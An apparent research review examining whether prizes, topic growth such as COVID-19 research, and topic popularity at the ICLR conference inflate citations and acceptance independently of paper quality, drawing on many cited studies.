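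Prizes might make topics grow faster by attracting funding, so Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 prizewinning topics that had received grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Before the prize, these topics had received about the same funding as their matched topics or slightly less, and their funding stayed level afterwards, but they still grew faster. The result was the same when every matched topic also had NIH funding.

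This rules out NIH money as the cause, but not money from other governments, companies or charities. Topics that grew without extra money also can't show what would have happened to a topic that received some. Yirka (2021), in *Prize winning topics found to deliver more science papers and citations*, reports the suggestion that giving more money to a topic probably wouldn't attract more scientists to it, but this doesn't follow from the grant data.

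Topic effects could matter more than author effects for a recognition-based reward. The citation predictor that Hoepner and colleagues trained cannot directly detect whether an author has won a prestigious appointment, but it can easily identify a topic from a title and abstract. If prizes make some topics grow, a model trained on citations could learn to favour those topics without any information about the prizes.

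### Did the judges see the rise coming?

Prize committees try to pick work that matters and often know a field well, so they may choose scientists and topics that were about to take off anyway. The prize would then predict the later growth without causing it. Both research teams designed their matching to deal with this problem, but it works better against some versions of the problem than others.

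Both studies matched winners with controls that had been growing at a similar rate, so earlier growth on the measures used can't by itself explain the judges' choices or the later difference. In the Hughes study, each pair of papers had collected citations at nearly the same rate up to the appointment. In the prize study, the two groups of topics had grown alike on six measures for ten years.

Matching on past citations can't account for what experts knew before citations reflected it. An expert might have heard that a technique was starting to work in other laboratories, or have understood from a new paper what it would make possible.

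In the Hughes study, the problem is greatest for papers published shortly before the appointment, which is also where the gain appears. A paper published ten years before the appointment has a long citation record to match on, while a paper from the year before has almost none. Two recent papers can look identical after a few months even if one is much better, and the winner's recent paper may have helped persuade the committee. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether committee members themselves were the source of the extra citations. Members of the National Academy of Sciences and existing Hughes investigators, the groups from which the committee came, accounted for only 0.2 of the 1.9 extra citations a year. The judges therefore probably didn't produce the gain by citing the winners, but they may still have foreseen it.

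The differences in the table do not settle the matter either. An author's reputation should help most when a paper is hard to judge, but an expert committee's private knowledge is also most valuable then, so both explanations predict larger gains for papers in obscure journals, on new subjects or by little-known authors. The absence of a clear gain for most older papers is better evidence, because those papers are well matched. It suggests that an author's new title does little for work that colleagues have already had time to assess.

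The timing in the prize study raises doubt about whether the prizes caused the extra growth. That growth began in the year after the award, but research often takes longer than a year to plan, carry out and publish, so some of the additional papers in that first year were probably under way before anyone knew who would win. The growth was also larger when the winner had started on the topic more recently. This is consistent with prizes drawing attention to new research opportunities, but also with judges being good at spotting them. Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal and leave the question open.

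Other research gives some support to the idea that judges recognize qualities that citations don't measure. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian et al., 2025) compared prizewinners with scientists of similar impact who hadn't won. The winners were more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways and to work across disciplines. Because the comparison covers whole careers, some of this work may have come after the prize, when winners had more freedom to try unusual projects.

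But judges also choose for reasons that have little to do with future growth. *The missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) examined 1,399 awards made by national bodies between 2015 and 2024. Researchers based in the awarding country received 471 of them, compared with the 336 expected if winners had been spread across countries like the most-cited researchers in their fields. The International Congress of Mathematicians, which awards the Fields Medal, has said that past winners were selected from a much larger group of mathematicians with at least as much impact. If many candidates are about equally good, matched contenders are a reasonable comparison, and judges' foresight is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

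The 40% and 33% figures for topics are therefore best read as upper estimates of the effect of prizes, although the loose link between winners and topics biases them downward. The Hughes result is stronger evidence that status alone can raise citations, but the effect is small and mostly limited to new papers.

### Evidence from near misses and weekend emails

A cleaner test compares narrow winners with narrow losers, since little except the decision separates them. Gelastopoulos and colleagues describe such a study by Bol and colleagues on a European grant competition. Applicants who scored just above the funding line later won grant money at about twice the rate of those just below it. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes such gaps to winners having more resources to spend on new applications and to losers no longer applying. The study measured later funding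 rather than citations, so it shows cumulative advantage in careers but not that readers judged anyone's papers differently.

Neglected problems could also lose researchers for reasons unrelated to their importance if the few people working on them narrowly miss grants and leave.

*Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) isolates a simpler cause, which is hearing about someone's work at all. When a journal invites a scientist to review a paper, the invitation gives details of the work and its author. Weekend arrival affects whether the scientist engages with the email, but presumably has nothing to do with the paper's quality. Using this variation in timing, the study estimates that scientists who saw an invitation cited the paper's corresponding author 0.021 to 0.029 more times a year, or one extra citation a year for every 35 to 47 scientists. The effect per person is tiny, but a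 prize announcement can reach thousands of people at once.

The design depends on weekend invitations being otherwise like weekday ones. If editors who work at weekends handle different kinds of papers, that difference could account for some of the effect.

A paper's venue can also confer status. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares language processing papers at specialist conferences with papers of similar content at general machine learning conferences. The general conference papers received about 75% more citations, and about 118% more when comparing papers by the same author. These gaps are far larger than the Hughes gain, but the matching is weaker. Papers with similar content can differ in quality, and authors may send their best work to the general conferences. Those conferences also have larger audiences, which could bring more citations even if nobody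 thought the papers were better.

Minor awards may do very little to increase citations. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found that 48 nominees for best paper averaged 26.0 citations, against 5.1 for other papers. Without one nominee, the paper on BERTimbau, a language model for Brazilian Portuguese, the nominees' average was also 5.1. Nominations at this conference neither generally identified papers that would be well cited nor visibly increased their citations. With so few nominees, though, a modest effect would be hard to detect.

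*Citation proximus* examines citations among 43,467 American economics papers. Past collaboration between authors was the strongest predictor of who cited whom, closely followed by similarity of content. Prestige mattered mainly for papers that were already highly cited, so it may not be the main influence on ordinary papers. The effect of similar content would favour papers on crowded topics, even if their authors had no reputation and readers never looked at citation counts.

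## COVID-19 research: citations and quality on a suddenly popular topic

Doctors in China reported the first cases of COVID-19 at the end of 2019, and by August 2021 researchers had published more than 210,000 papers on the disease. The main weakness of the prize studies is that judges may have favoured topics that were about to take off. Research on COVID-19 avoids this problem because no committee chose the subject for its scientific promise. But the pandemic made this research much more useful as well as popular, so high citation counts could reflect either.

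### How growth alone raises citations

Early papers can gain citations because their topic grows, without being any better than other papers. Their average citation count is the number of later papers, multiplied by the number of early papers each one cites, divided by the total number of early papers. If 100 later papers each cite ten of a topic's 100 early papers, the average is 10 citations, and if 300 do so, it is 30. Sjögårde and Didegah (2021) describe this mechanism in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* and point out that it may be unrelated to the quality of the papers.

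The benefit depends on how many papers follow. If another 300 papers follow the 300 newcomers, and each cites ten of them, the newcomers average only 10 citations. If only 100 papers follow, the newcomers average 3.3. Joining a topic at its peak can therefore bring fewer citations than working on a small topic that stays the same size.

A new subject also benefits when analysts count only citations to recent papers. Authors writing about a new disease have only recent papers on it to cite, while authors on an established subject cite papers from many different years, so most of those papers collect citations slowly. The new subject therefore looks stronger, even if authors on both give the same number of references.

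### Citations in 2020 and 2021

Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues (2022), in *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite*, counted citations in Scopus, a large database of publications, up to 1 August 2021. Of the 5.7 million items listed there as published since the start of 2020, 4% were on COVID-19. These received 20% of the citations and included 98 of the 100 most cited items.

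COVID-19 papers published in 2020 received, on average, 8.4 times as many citations as other papers from that year. They were cited more in all but one of the 129 disciplines that had published more than 50 of them, the exception being computational theory and mathematics. In general and internal medicine, COVID-19 papers made up 17% of the items from 2020 and 2021 and received 79% of the citations.

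Growth and newness could explain a gap of this size. Across both years, the average COVID-19 item had 8.7 citations and the average other item had 1.3. Suppose that the only recent work cited in COVID-19 papers was other COVID-19 papers, and that papers on other subjects cited no recent work on COVID-19. To produce those averages, the average COVID-19 paper would have to cite 8.7 recent papers, and the average other paper 1.3. In data that Sjögårde and Didegah collected on earlier papers, articles in infectious disease medicine had about 36 references each, so nine references to recent work on the same disease would not be unusual. COVID-19 papers could therefore have had this lead without being better than other papers, although the calculation doesn't show that they were no better.

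Journals differ in how often their papers are cited, so it is fairer to compare papers within the same journal. *Comparison of citation rates between Covid-19 and non-Covid-19 articles* (Brandt, Ghozy and colleagues, 2022) did this for 24 leading journals, averaging citations separately for each journal's COVID-19 papers and its other papers from 2020 and 2021. The median of the 24 averages was 120.79 for COVID-19 papers and 21.63 for the others, a ratio of about 5.6.

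Brandt and colleagues report that COVID-19 papers received only 84% more citations after adjustment for field and number of articles, but they probably misread their own results. They treat a coefficient of 1.84 as a ratio of citation rates, yet the same column contains negative values, and a ratio of citation rates can't be negative. The coefficient is almost certainly the natural logarithm of the ratio, which would mean that COVID-19 papers received about 6.3 times as many citations, close to the unadjusted ratio.

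The citations went to a different group of scientists than usual. Ioannidis and colleagues examined 84,757 scientists with at least 100 citations to their work from 2020 and 2021. The correlation between these scientists' career citation totals and citations to their recent work was 0.46 for other subjects and −0.03 for COVID-19, so career totals did little to predict who would be highly cited on the new subject. The most cited papers of the period came from China in the first weeks of the pandemic and described the disease and its spread. Almost all of the 110 scientists who received at least 10,000 citations for COVID-19 work had written these papers, and many of them were little known before.

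One virologist who had long studied coronaviruses rose from 48,045th in 2019 to 362nd in 2020 in a ranking of scientists by citations received in a single year. The ranking counts citations to all of a scientist's papers, so some of the rise may have come from papers published before the pandemic. The merit of those papers hadn't changed, but they had suddenly become relevant to many more people.

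### The decline after 2021

COVID-19 papers' early lead in citations didn't last. Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce*, followed the literature to 1 August 2024, when Scopus listed 718,660 items on COVID-19. The subject's share of all new publications peaked at 4.7% in September 2021 and was still 1.9% in July 2024. Its share of each month's citations to work published since the start of 2020 fell much further, from 37% in April 2020 to 3% by mid-2024.

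Part of this fall comes from how the share is calculated. In April 2020 it covered only papers a few months old, which authors on other subjects seldom cite. By 2024 it covered more than four years of research on other subjects. But COVID-19 items made up 3.6% of all publications in the period, so a 3% share of citations means the average COVID-19 item was by then receiving slightly fewer citations than the average item on other subjects.

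The table shows how many of the 100 most cited papers from each year were about COVID-19, according to the 2024 study. Each column gives the count as of a different date.

| Year of publication | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 92 | 92 | 84 | 69 | 65 |
| 2021 | – | 57 | 47 | 30 | 24 |
| 2022 | – | – | 47 | 29 | 19 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 4 | 7 |
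| 2024 (to August) | – | – | – | – | 5 |

The 2022 study reports slightly more COVID-19 papers among the top 100 papers from 2020, with 97 as of August 2021. It used an older copy of the database, which may explain the difference. In both studies, COVID-19 papers made up most of the top of the list in 2020 and a smaller share later.

Papers from 2020 gradually lost places as research on slower subjects caught up, but most of them stayed in the top 100. Papers from later years did much worse. The topic's growth and decline would produce this gap, because the early papers had hundreds of thousands of successors to cite them, while those from 2023 appeared when the topic was shrinking. The gap would also be expected if the research became less useful, since the first description of a new disease answers a more urgent question than a similar description three years later usually does.

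Research on COVID-19 declined more slowly than citations to it. By the summer of 2023, recorded deaths from the disease had fallen by more than 95% from their last peak in February 2022, but a year later the subject's share of publications was still only 60% below its peak. Some of those papers presumably described work that had started much earlier. Some researchers had also built their careers on the subject, since COVID-19 work accounted for more than half of all citations to 584,397 authors. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that teams may not find it easy to return to their previous research.

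The same delay could affect a recognition-based reward. A model trained to predict citations from papers published in 2020 would have learned to strongly favour COVID-19 papers, and that preference would have been out of date by 2023.

### Weaker methods in the early papers

Several teams used standard checklists to compare the methods of COVID-19 papers with those of other medical research. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) assessed 686 clinical studies found in a search up to 14 May 2020. The team matched 539 of them to a comparison article with the same study design, published in the same journal in the previous year.

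Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, assessed 165 papers, 54 of them about COVID-19, from the first months of the pandemic in four leading medical journals, the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They rated each paper's risk of bias, the danger that flaws in a study's design or conduct have distorted its result. Zdravkovic, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications*, scored 65 original articles published in the same journals except the *BMJ* between 12 March and 12 April 2020, of which only 13 were about COVID-19.

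| Measure | Study | COVID-19 papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies describing a series of patients, average score out of 5 | Jung and colleagues | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Studies following groups of patients over time, average score out of 8 | Jung and colleagues | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Studies of diagnostic tests with a low risk of bias | Jung and colleagues | 23% | 45% |
| Median time from submission to acceptance | Jung and colleagues | 13 days | 110 days |
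| Papers with a low risk of bias | Quinn and colleagues | 33% | 73% |
| Original articles, average score out of 28 | Zdravkovic and colleagues | 12.6 | 23.7 |

Some of this gap was unavoidable. In the four journals, the median follow-up was 4 weeks for COVID-19 studies and 52 weeks for the others. Nobody could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year by May 2020. Randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance and usually give the most reliable evidence, also take time to organise. They made up 11% of the COVID-19 papers and 53% of the rest.

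The type of study doesn't explain the whole gap. After adjusting for study design, journal and several other factors, Quinn and colleagues found that the odds of a low risk of bias were still about six times higher for papers on other subjects than for COVID-19 papers. Among observational studies, 32% of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 61% of the others. COVID-19 papers also left out more of the information listed in reporting guidelines. A shortage of time is a weaker excuse for these omissions, because the researchers already had the information.

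Faster review may have let weaker papers through. Among the COVID-19 studies that Jung and colleagues assessed, two common types scored lower when journals had accepted them in less than 13 days. But this doesn't show that speed caused the lower scores, since journals might also be quicker to accept short, simple studies that score badly on a checklist.

Quinn and colleagues concealed the subject of each paper from the statistician who analysed the scores, but the raters had to read the papers, so they knew which ones were about COVID-19. Scientists and journalists were already debating the quality of pandemic research, which could have led raters to expect more flaws in those papers. The gap is probably too large for rater bias to explain all of it, although nobody tested this.

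### Low scores, high citations

Together, these results don't show that worse papers received many more citations, because the quality assessments and citation counts cover different sets of papers. Jung and colleagues and Quinn and colleagues assessed clinical studies from the first few months of 2020. The large citation counts cover everything published up to August 2021 or the end of that year, including laboratory research, later trials and opinion pieces. The early studies were probably weaker than later ones, for which researchers had more time and more patients.

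Zdravkovic and colleagues measured methods and citations for the same papers. By August 2020, the 13 COVID-19 articles had a median of 334 citations and the other 52 had a median of 10. The COVID-19 articles scored lower on methods, partly because the checklist awards points for features that many observational studies can't have, such as randomisation. Leaving out the criteria that didn't apply to a paper narrowed the gap, but the COVID-19 articles still scored lower, with 72% of the available points compared with 91% for the others.

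The sample is small, with only 13 COVID-19 articles from one month. The study also compares two groups, so it can't show whether better COVID-19 papers received more citations than worse ones. In 2022, Ioannidis and colleagues knew of no large study that had compared quality scores with citations within the COVID-19 literature. In *The most influential COVID-19 articles*, Ahmad, Degiannis and colleagues reviewed 100 influential papers and concluded that early research on a pandemic can be highly cited whatever its level of evidence.

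Even a perfect checklist of methods would measure only a paper's soundness, not its originality or its value to science and society, in the terms that Aksnes and colleagues use. A doctor treating the first COVID-19 patients in March 2020 had good reason to read a short, uncontrolled description of a few dozen earlier cases, because little else was available. A rigorous trial on heart disease couldn't have answered the same questions. Many of the early papers were therefore useful despite their weak methods, and deserved at least some of their extra citations.

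Usefulness is a less convincing explanation in other cases. Among the 300 authors with the highest citation impact for COVID-19 work, the 2024 study found 41 editors, journalists and columnists. Another 23 had received most of their COVID-19 citations for items such as opinion pieces and letters. Many of these pieces contained little or no data but came out very early, so they were available for the many later papers to cite.

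Early reports that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19 also received a great many citations, but later trials did not confirm any benefit for outcomes such as survival. Some of those citations must have come from critics, so they don't all reflect trust in the results. A training signal that only counts citations would still reward the reports.

COVID-19 papers almost certainly had a topic premium, since the growth of the literature alone gave early papers more chances to be cited. The size of the premium is unknown because the citation ratios of 5.6 and 8.4 also include citations the papers earned by being useful, and no study has separated the two.

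### Was the pandemic an exception?

In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) found that the number of authors publishing on COVID-19 had grown far faster than the numbers for H1N1 influenza, Zika, Ebola, HIV/AIDS or tuberculosis. But the pattern of growth and decline was more familiar. The 2024 study shows that papers on H1N1, Zika and Ebola also became a larger share of science and then quickly declined.

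The same effect was smaller in economics, where researchers studied the consequences of the disease. *The influence of Covid-19 on publications in economics* examines five series of working papers, which economists circulate before journal publication. Papers on COVID-19 averaged about six more citations than the others, and almost 12 more in the series of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The difference remained after adjustment for the number of authors, the subject area and the series. However, most papers had at most one citation, so a small number of heavily cited papers must account for much of the gap.

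Sjögårde and Didegah studied topic growth before the pandemic. They sorted about 94,000 articles and reviews published in 2015 in eight disciplines, from psychology to geology, into more than 4,500 topics, using a computer to group them by citation links. They calculated each topic's growth ratio, the number of papers published in 2016–2018 divided by the number published in 2013–2015. They related this ratio to the citations the 2015 papers had received by March 2021, holding constant the journal's impact factor, the number of authors and the number of references.

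Papers on faster-growing topics received more citations in all eight disciplines. An increase of one in the growth ratio, such as from steady output to a doubling, multiplied the odds of receiving more than three citations by between 1.68 (political science and economics) and 3.0 (psychology). For example, if half the psychology papers on a steady topic received more than three citations (odds of 1 to 1), 75% would do so on a topic that doubled (odds of 3 to 1).

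Most topics grew much less, with average ratios between 1.1 and 1.6 across disciplines. An increase of 0.2 in the ratio would raise the odds by about 11% in political science and 25% in psychology, so working on a moderately growing topic brought a fairly small advantage. The advantage was larger for papers that were already well cited. In chemistry, the discipline with the largest effect, doubling a steady topic's output added about 13 citations for a paper in the middle of the distribution and about 30 for one near the top. These comparisons are between papers in the same broad discipline, so field normalisation at that level would leave most of the advantage in place.

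Sjögårde and Didegah acknowledge that their study doesn't measure quality. They point out that a groundbreaking paper can start a topic and make it grow, and such a paper would deserve its citations. But only a few early papers on any topic can be groundbreaking, and the rest may be ordinary and still gain citations from newcomers to the topic.

The method of sorting papers into topics may also exaggerate the effect. It grouped papers that cite one another, using citations up to 2021. If a 2015 paper attracted many citations for any reason, the papers citing it would tend to be placed in its topic, which would then appear to have grown. Sorting papers by their wording would be less prone to this bias. The size of the bias is unknown, and it doesn't affect the calculation of growth.

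A topic can also grow quickly without an emergency. Sjögårde and Didegah mention the h-index, a measure of a scientist's output and citations that the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. The number of papers about it grew rapidly, and citations on the topic rose briefly, in what other researchers have called a bubble.

New topics, by contrast, don't always attract more citations. In *Do New Research Issues Attract More Citations?*, Thelwall and Sud (2021) looked for words that had become more common in one year than in the previous four, across 25 subject categories. Papers using these words were usually cited more in some fields, such as organic chemistry, and less in others, such as history. They suggest that one reason is that some new topics come from temporary events, such as disease outbreaks, or from a journal's special issue. Interest in these topics may fade before the papers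 attract many citations. New topics therefore seem to bring extra citations mainly when they continue to grow.

### Popularity and reliability

Popularity might also make research less reliable. If one team tests a drug that doesn't work, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of a false positive is 5%. If 20 teams test it independently, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If journals prefer positive results, readers may see a false positive but none of the negative results. Competition to publish first could also encourage teams to cut corners.

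In *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (2009), Thomas Pfeiffer and Robert Hoffmann tested whether research on popular topics is less reliable. They compared published claims about which proteins interact with the results of large-scale laboratory experiments, which provided an independent check. Individual claims were more often wrong when they concerned popular proteins. Repeated testing by separate teams also distorted the overall evidence on an interaction. The study covers one branch of biology, and false positives may be easier or harder to produce and publish in other subjects.

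By 30 June 2020, according to Jung and colleagues, researchers had registered 230 trials of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on the American government's trial register. If all of them had gone ahead and the drug had no effect, about six would have shown a statistically significant benefit by chance, because the 5% threshold allows for errors in both directions and only half of those errors would favour the drug.

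But errors on crowded topics also come to light sooner. Of the papers that Quinn and colleagues assessed, 13% of those on COVID-19 were later retracted or had major corrections, compared with none of the others. The COVID-19 papers could have been worse, many more people could have been checking them, or both. Hydroxychloroquine's popularity encouraged the large trials that discredited it. A false claim on a quiet topic might have received far fewer citations, but it could also have stood for years because nobody tried to repeat the work.

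## Acceptance by topic at the ICLR conference

A growing topic raises citations almost automatically, because later papers on the topic cite earlier ones. This does not affect conference acceptance, because reviewers read a submission before most of the papers that might cite it exist. If a conference accepts papers on popular topics at a higher rate, the cause must be the papers, the people who judge them or chance. ICLR is especially useful for studying this because it publishes reviews and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

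### How ICLR decides

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes ICLR's review process, which runs on a website called OpenReview. Authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Each paper usually gets three or four reviews. After the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and can see one another's assessments. An area chair then recommends a decision, as at NeurIPS. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) works in much the same way, but of the three conferences, only ICLR keeps a public page for every paper.

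Each reviewer gives an overall score, nominally from 1 to 10, and most decisions follow the average. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that used only a paper's average score and whether it came from a top-ten university. The model correctly predicted 92% of held-out ICLR 2020 decisions. Average scores predict decisions much less well in the middle of the range. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 2017 to 2025 ICLR accepted 32.7% of papers with an average between 5 and 6. The area chair's judgement matters most for these papers, so a topic's popularity could also have the most effect on them.

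### Acceptance rates for 146 topics

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on topics. The researchers collected 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. A computer converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped papers with similar numbers into 322 topics. They then assigned papers to topics by searching for each topic's typical words, so a paper could belong to several topics or to none. For most comparisons, they kept the 146 topics with at least 250 papers, including at least 30 with scores near the borderline.

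ICLR accepted 30.4% of all the papers. Rates by topic ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a method of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. Some topics would stand out by luck in a list this long, but 19 still differed from the overall rate after the strictest correction for this. They include robot manipulation, which had a higher rate, and medical imaging and graph contrastive learning (a way of training models on network-shaped data), which had lower rates.

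Xu and colleagues also estimated the score at which a paper on each topic has an even chance of acceptance. They adjusted the scores so that every year had the same average and spread, and then fitted a curve for each topic:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The chance of acceptance is 50% when a + b × score equals zero, so at a score of −a/b. This score was lowest for chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, at 4.94. It was highest for activation functions, the simple formulas that the units of a neural network apply to their inputs, at 5.75. On average, a paper on activation functions needed about 0.8 points more than one on chain-of-thought to have a 50% chance.

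### The eightfold gap at equal scores

The same difference appears without a fitted curve. Xu and colleagues took all papers with an average score within 0.125 of a given value and calculated the acceptance rate for each topic with at least 50 such papers.

| Average score | Topics compared | All papers | Five topics with the highest rates | Five topics with the lowest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
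| 4.0 | 76 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 62 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 55 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 40 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 36 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

Among papers with scores of 4.5 and 5.0, the top five topics had eight times the acceptance rate of the bottom five. Xu and colleagues stress that this is the largest ratio they observed, not a typical one. It probably greatly overstates the effect of topic, for two reasons.

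Chance could explain some of the gap between topics. Among papers with scores near 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged only 84 papers each, and the five with the lowest averaged 72. If all 55 topics were about this size and had the same true acceptance rate of 29.6%, chance alone would put the top five at roughly 38% and the bottom five at roughly 21%.

The table also combines six years of unadjusted scores, and the meaning of a score changed over that time. Among the growing topics that Xu and colleagues examined, the typical paper scored 5.46 in 2025 and 4.29 in 2026. A score of 5.0 was therefore below the middle of that group in 2025 but well above it in 2026, while the conference's acceptance rate fell only slightly. As a result, papers scoring 5.0 would appear to be accepted more easily in a topic with most of its papers in 2026 than in one that peaked in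 2022, even if area chairs treated both topics the same.

Xu and colleagues avoid the second problem by also comparing topics within 2026 alone. Among papers scoring near 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. This gap may be mostly chance, since two topics with 80 papers each at this score and the same true acceptance rate of 50% would have a median gap of about 5 points. Chance would explain less of the gap if the topics had many more papers, but Xu and colleagues don't report topic sizes for this comparison.

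A better test uses all the papers at once. Xu and colleagues predicted 48,800 decisions from score and year, with a different curve for each year, and then checked whether adding the 146 topic labels improved the prediction. If topic made no difference, the statistic measuring the improvement would average 146, and a value at least as high as the observed 180.4 would occur about 3% of the time. So topic probably does affect decisions at a given score, but not by much, because large and widespread gaps among this many papers would have produced a far higher value.

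Most of the difference between topics therefore arises earlier, when reviewers score the papers. The 20 topics with the highest acceptance rates had an average adjusted score of 5.11, and the 20 with the lowest had 4.49.

### Growth and size

Xu and colleagues compared two groups of ICLR topics: ten that were almost absent in 2023 and then grew fastest, and ten older ones that were shrinking or growing slowly. The table shows five from each group.

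| Topic | Submissions, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted, 2025 | Accepted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast-growing** | | | | |
| Test-time scaling (using more computation when a model answers) | 34 | 323 | 55.9% | 37.5% |
| Masked diffusion language models | 116 | 306 | 41.4% | 37.3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 85 | 327 | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| Language models as judges | 72 | 230 | 41.7% | 29.1% |
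| Language-model agents | 107 | 318 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| **Older** | | | | |
| Gradient descent (the standard training method) | 261 | 275 | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| Activation functions | 79 | 74 | 31.6% | 33.8% |
| Graph neural networks | 416 | 444 | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Convolutional networks (an older design for images) | 165 | 168 | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| Active learning (letting a model choose its training examples) | 56 | 60 | 17.9% | 15.0% |

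On average, the ten fast-growing topics had an acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025 and 32.5% in 2026, while the ten older ones had 27.5% and 24.6%. (The paper's text gives the 2025 gap as 16 points, but its averages differ by 13.) The rates for the whole conference were 32.2% and 28.5%, so the advantage of new and fast-growing topics over the conference as a whole halved within a year, from about eight points to four.

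This advantage may be partly why the topics grew. Xu and colleagues ranked topics by their growth between 2025 and 2026, and researchers who saw that ICLR had accepted 19 of 34 papers on test-time scaling had good reason to write another. A list of the fastest-growing topics would then include many that had done well in 2025.

The pattern also has many exceptions. Papers on language-model agents tripled in number but had a below-average acceptance rate in both years. Submissions on gradient descent, activation functions and bandits (methods for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs) barely grew or shrank, yet all three topics had above-average acceptance rates in 2026. Across ICLR's own broad subject areas, growth in submissions from 2024 to 2026 had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the change in acceptance rate. Submissions in the datasets and benchmarks area grew by 459% while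 its acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points, about as much as the whole conference's rate fell between 2025 and 2026 alone.

A topic's size seems to matter even less, although Xu and colleagues don't test this. Graph neural networks had more submissions in 2026 than any other topic in the comparison and one of the lowest acceptance rates. A topic's acceptance rate can also change quickly. The rate for the broad area of graph and geometry learning went from 4.9 points above the conference average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026.

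### Better papers, stricter reviewers or area chairs' corrections

New topics may attract better papers. When a method has just begun to work, a competent team can still make a large improvement, while networks that have been studied for a decade may offer only small ones. Able researchers also tend to move to promising subjects early. In 2025 reviewers gave papers on fast-growing topics higher scores and area chairs accepted more of them, as this explanation predicts. But reviewers excited about a fashionable subject would also have given higher scores. In 2026 the two groups had nearly equal median scores, 4.29 and 4.22, but their acceptance rates still differed by 7.9 percentage points. This looks like favouritism by area chairs, though the median is a poor guide to the strongest third of submissions, where nearly all acceptances come from.

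Reviewers in some areas may also be stricter than in others. People who review papers on chain-of-thought rarely review papers on activation functions, so the two groups may use the scale differently. If chain-of-thought reviewers mark harshly, a 5 from them indicates a better paper than a 5 from other reviewers, and an area chair who accepts it is correcting for their strictness. The low even-chance score for chain-of-thought would then be fair. Xu and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which stricter reviewers are more expert. Topics with a high even-chance score should then have more confident reviewers, but there was no significant correlation (−0.10). This is only weak evidence against that version, because self-rated confidence is a poor measure of expertise.

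Area chairs may instead be using information that the scores leave out, such as the written reviews or the authors' replies. Xu and colleagues added the length of reviews, the spread of scores, the number of replies and, for recent years, ratings of soundness, contribution and presentation to their prediction, but the effect of topic didn't shrink. The text of the reviews and replies may still contain information that these measures miss.

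Some of the area chairs' extra information has little to do with quality. Tran and colleagues found that at ICLR 2020, a paper from a top-ten university had the same chance of acceptance as a paper from elsewhere whose average review score was 0.15 points higher. Most of this advantage came from three universities. If an institution's name can influence area chairs, a subject's reputation presumably can too.

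The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because ICLR has no measure of quality that is independent of the reviewers. Xu and colleagues suggest that it would help to have reviewers from different areas score the same few "anchor" papers, which would show who marks harshly. They also want conferences to publish acceptance rates by area and score. Their findings apply only to ICLR for now. They tried to repeat the analysis on NeurIPS 2024, but researchers rarely make the reviews of their rejected papers public there, and only 268 such papers were available.

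### A trial of herding among reviewers

If reviewers favour popular topics, they might do so by copying one another. The reviewer who opens the discussion of a paper is much like the first person in an information cascade. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested for herding in discussions during ICML 2020's review process.

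The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed near the borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 of these, picked at random, they asked the reviewer with the highest initial score to start the discussion and later asked the reviewer with the lowest score to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Because they asked both reviewers in every case, the participants were about the same and only the order differed. Neither reviewers nor area chairs knew about the experiment.

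The requests influenced who opened the discussions. Where a reviewer opened the discussion, the opener's initial score averaged 4.03 out of 6 in the group with favourable openers and 2.76 in the other. If reviewers followed the opener, ICML should have accepted more papers from the first group, but it accepted 21% of that group's papers and 25% of the other's. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval allows for an advantage of at most one percentage point for papers with a favourable opener.

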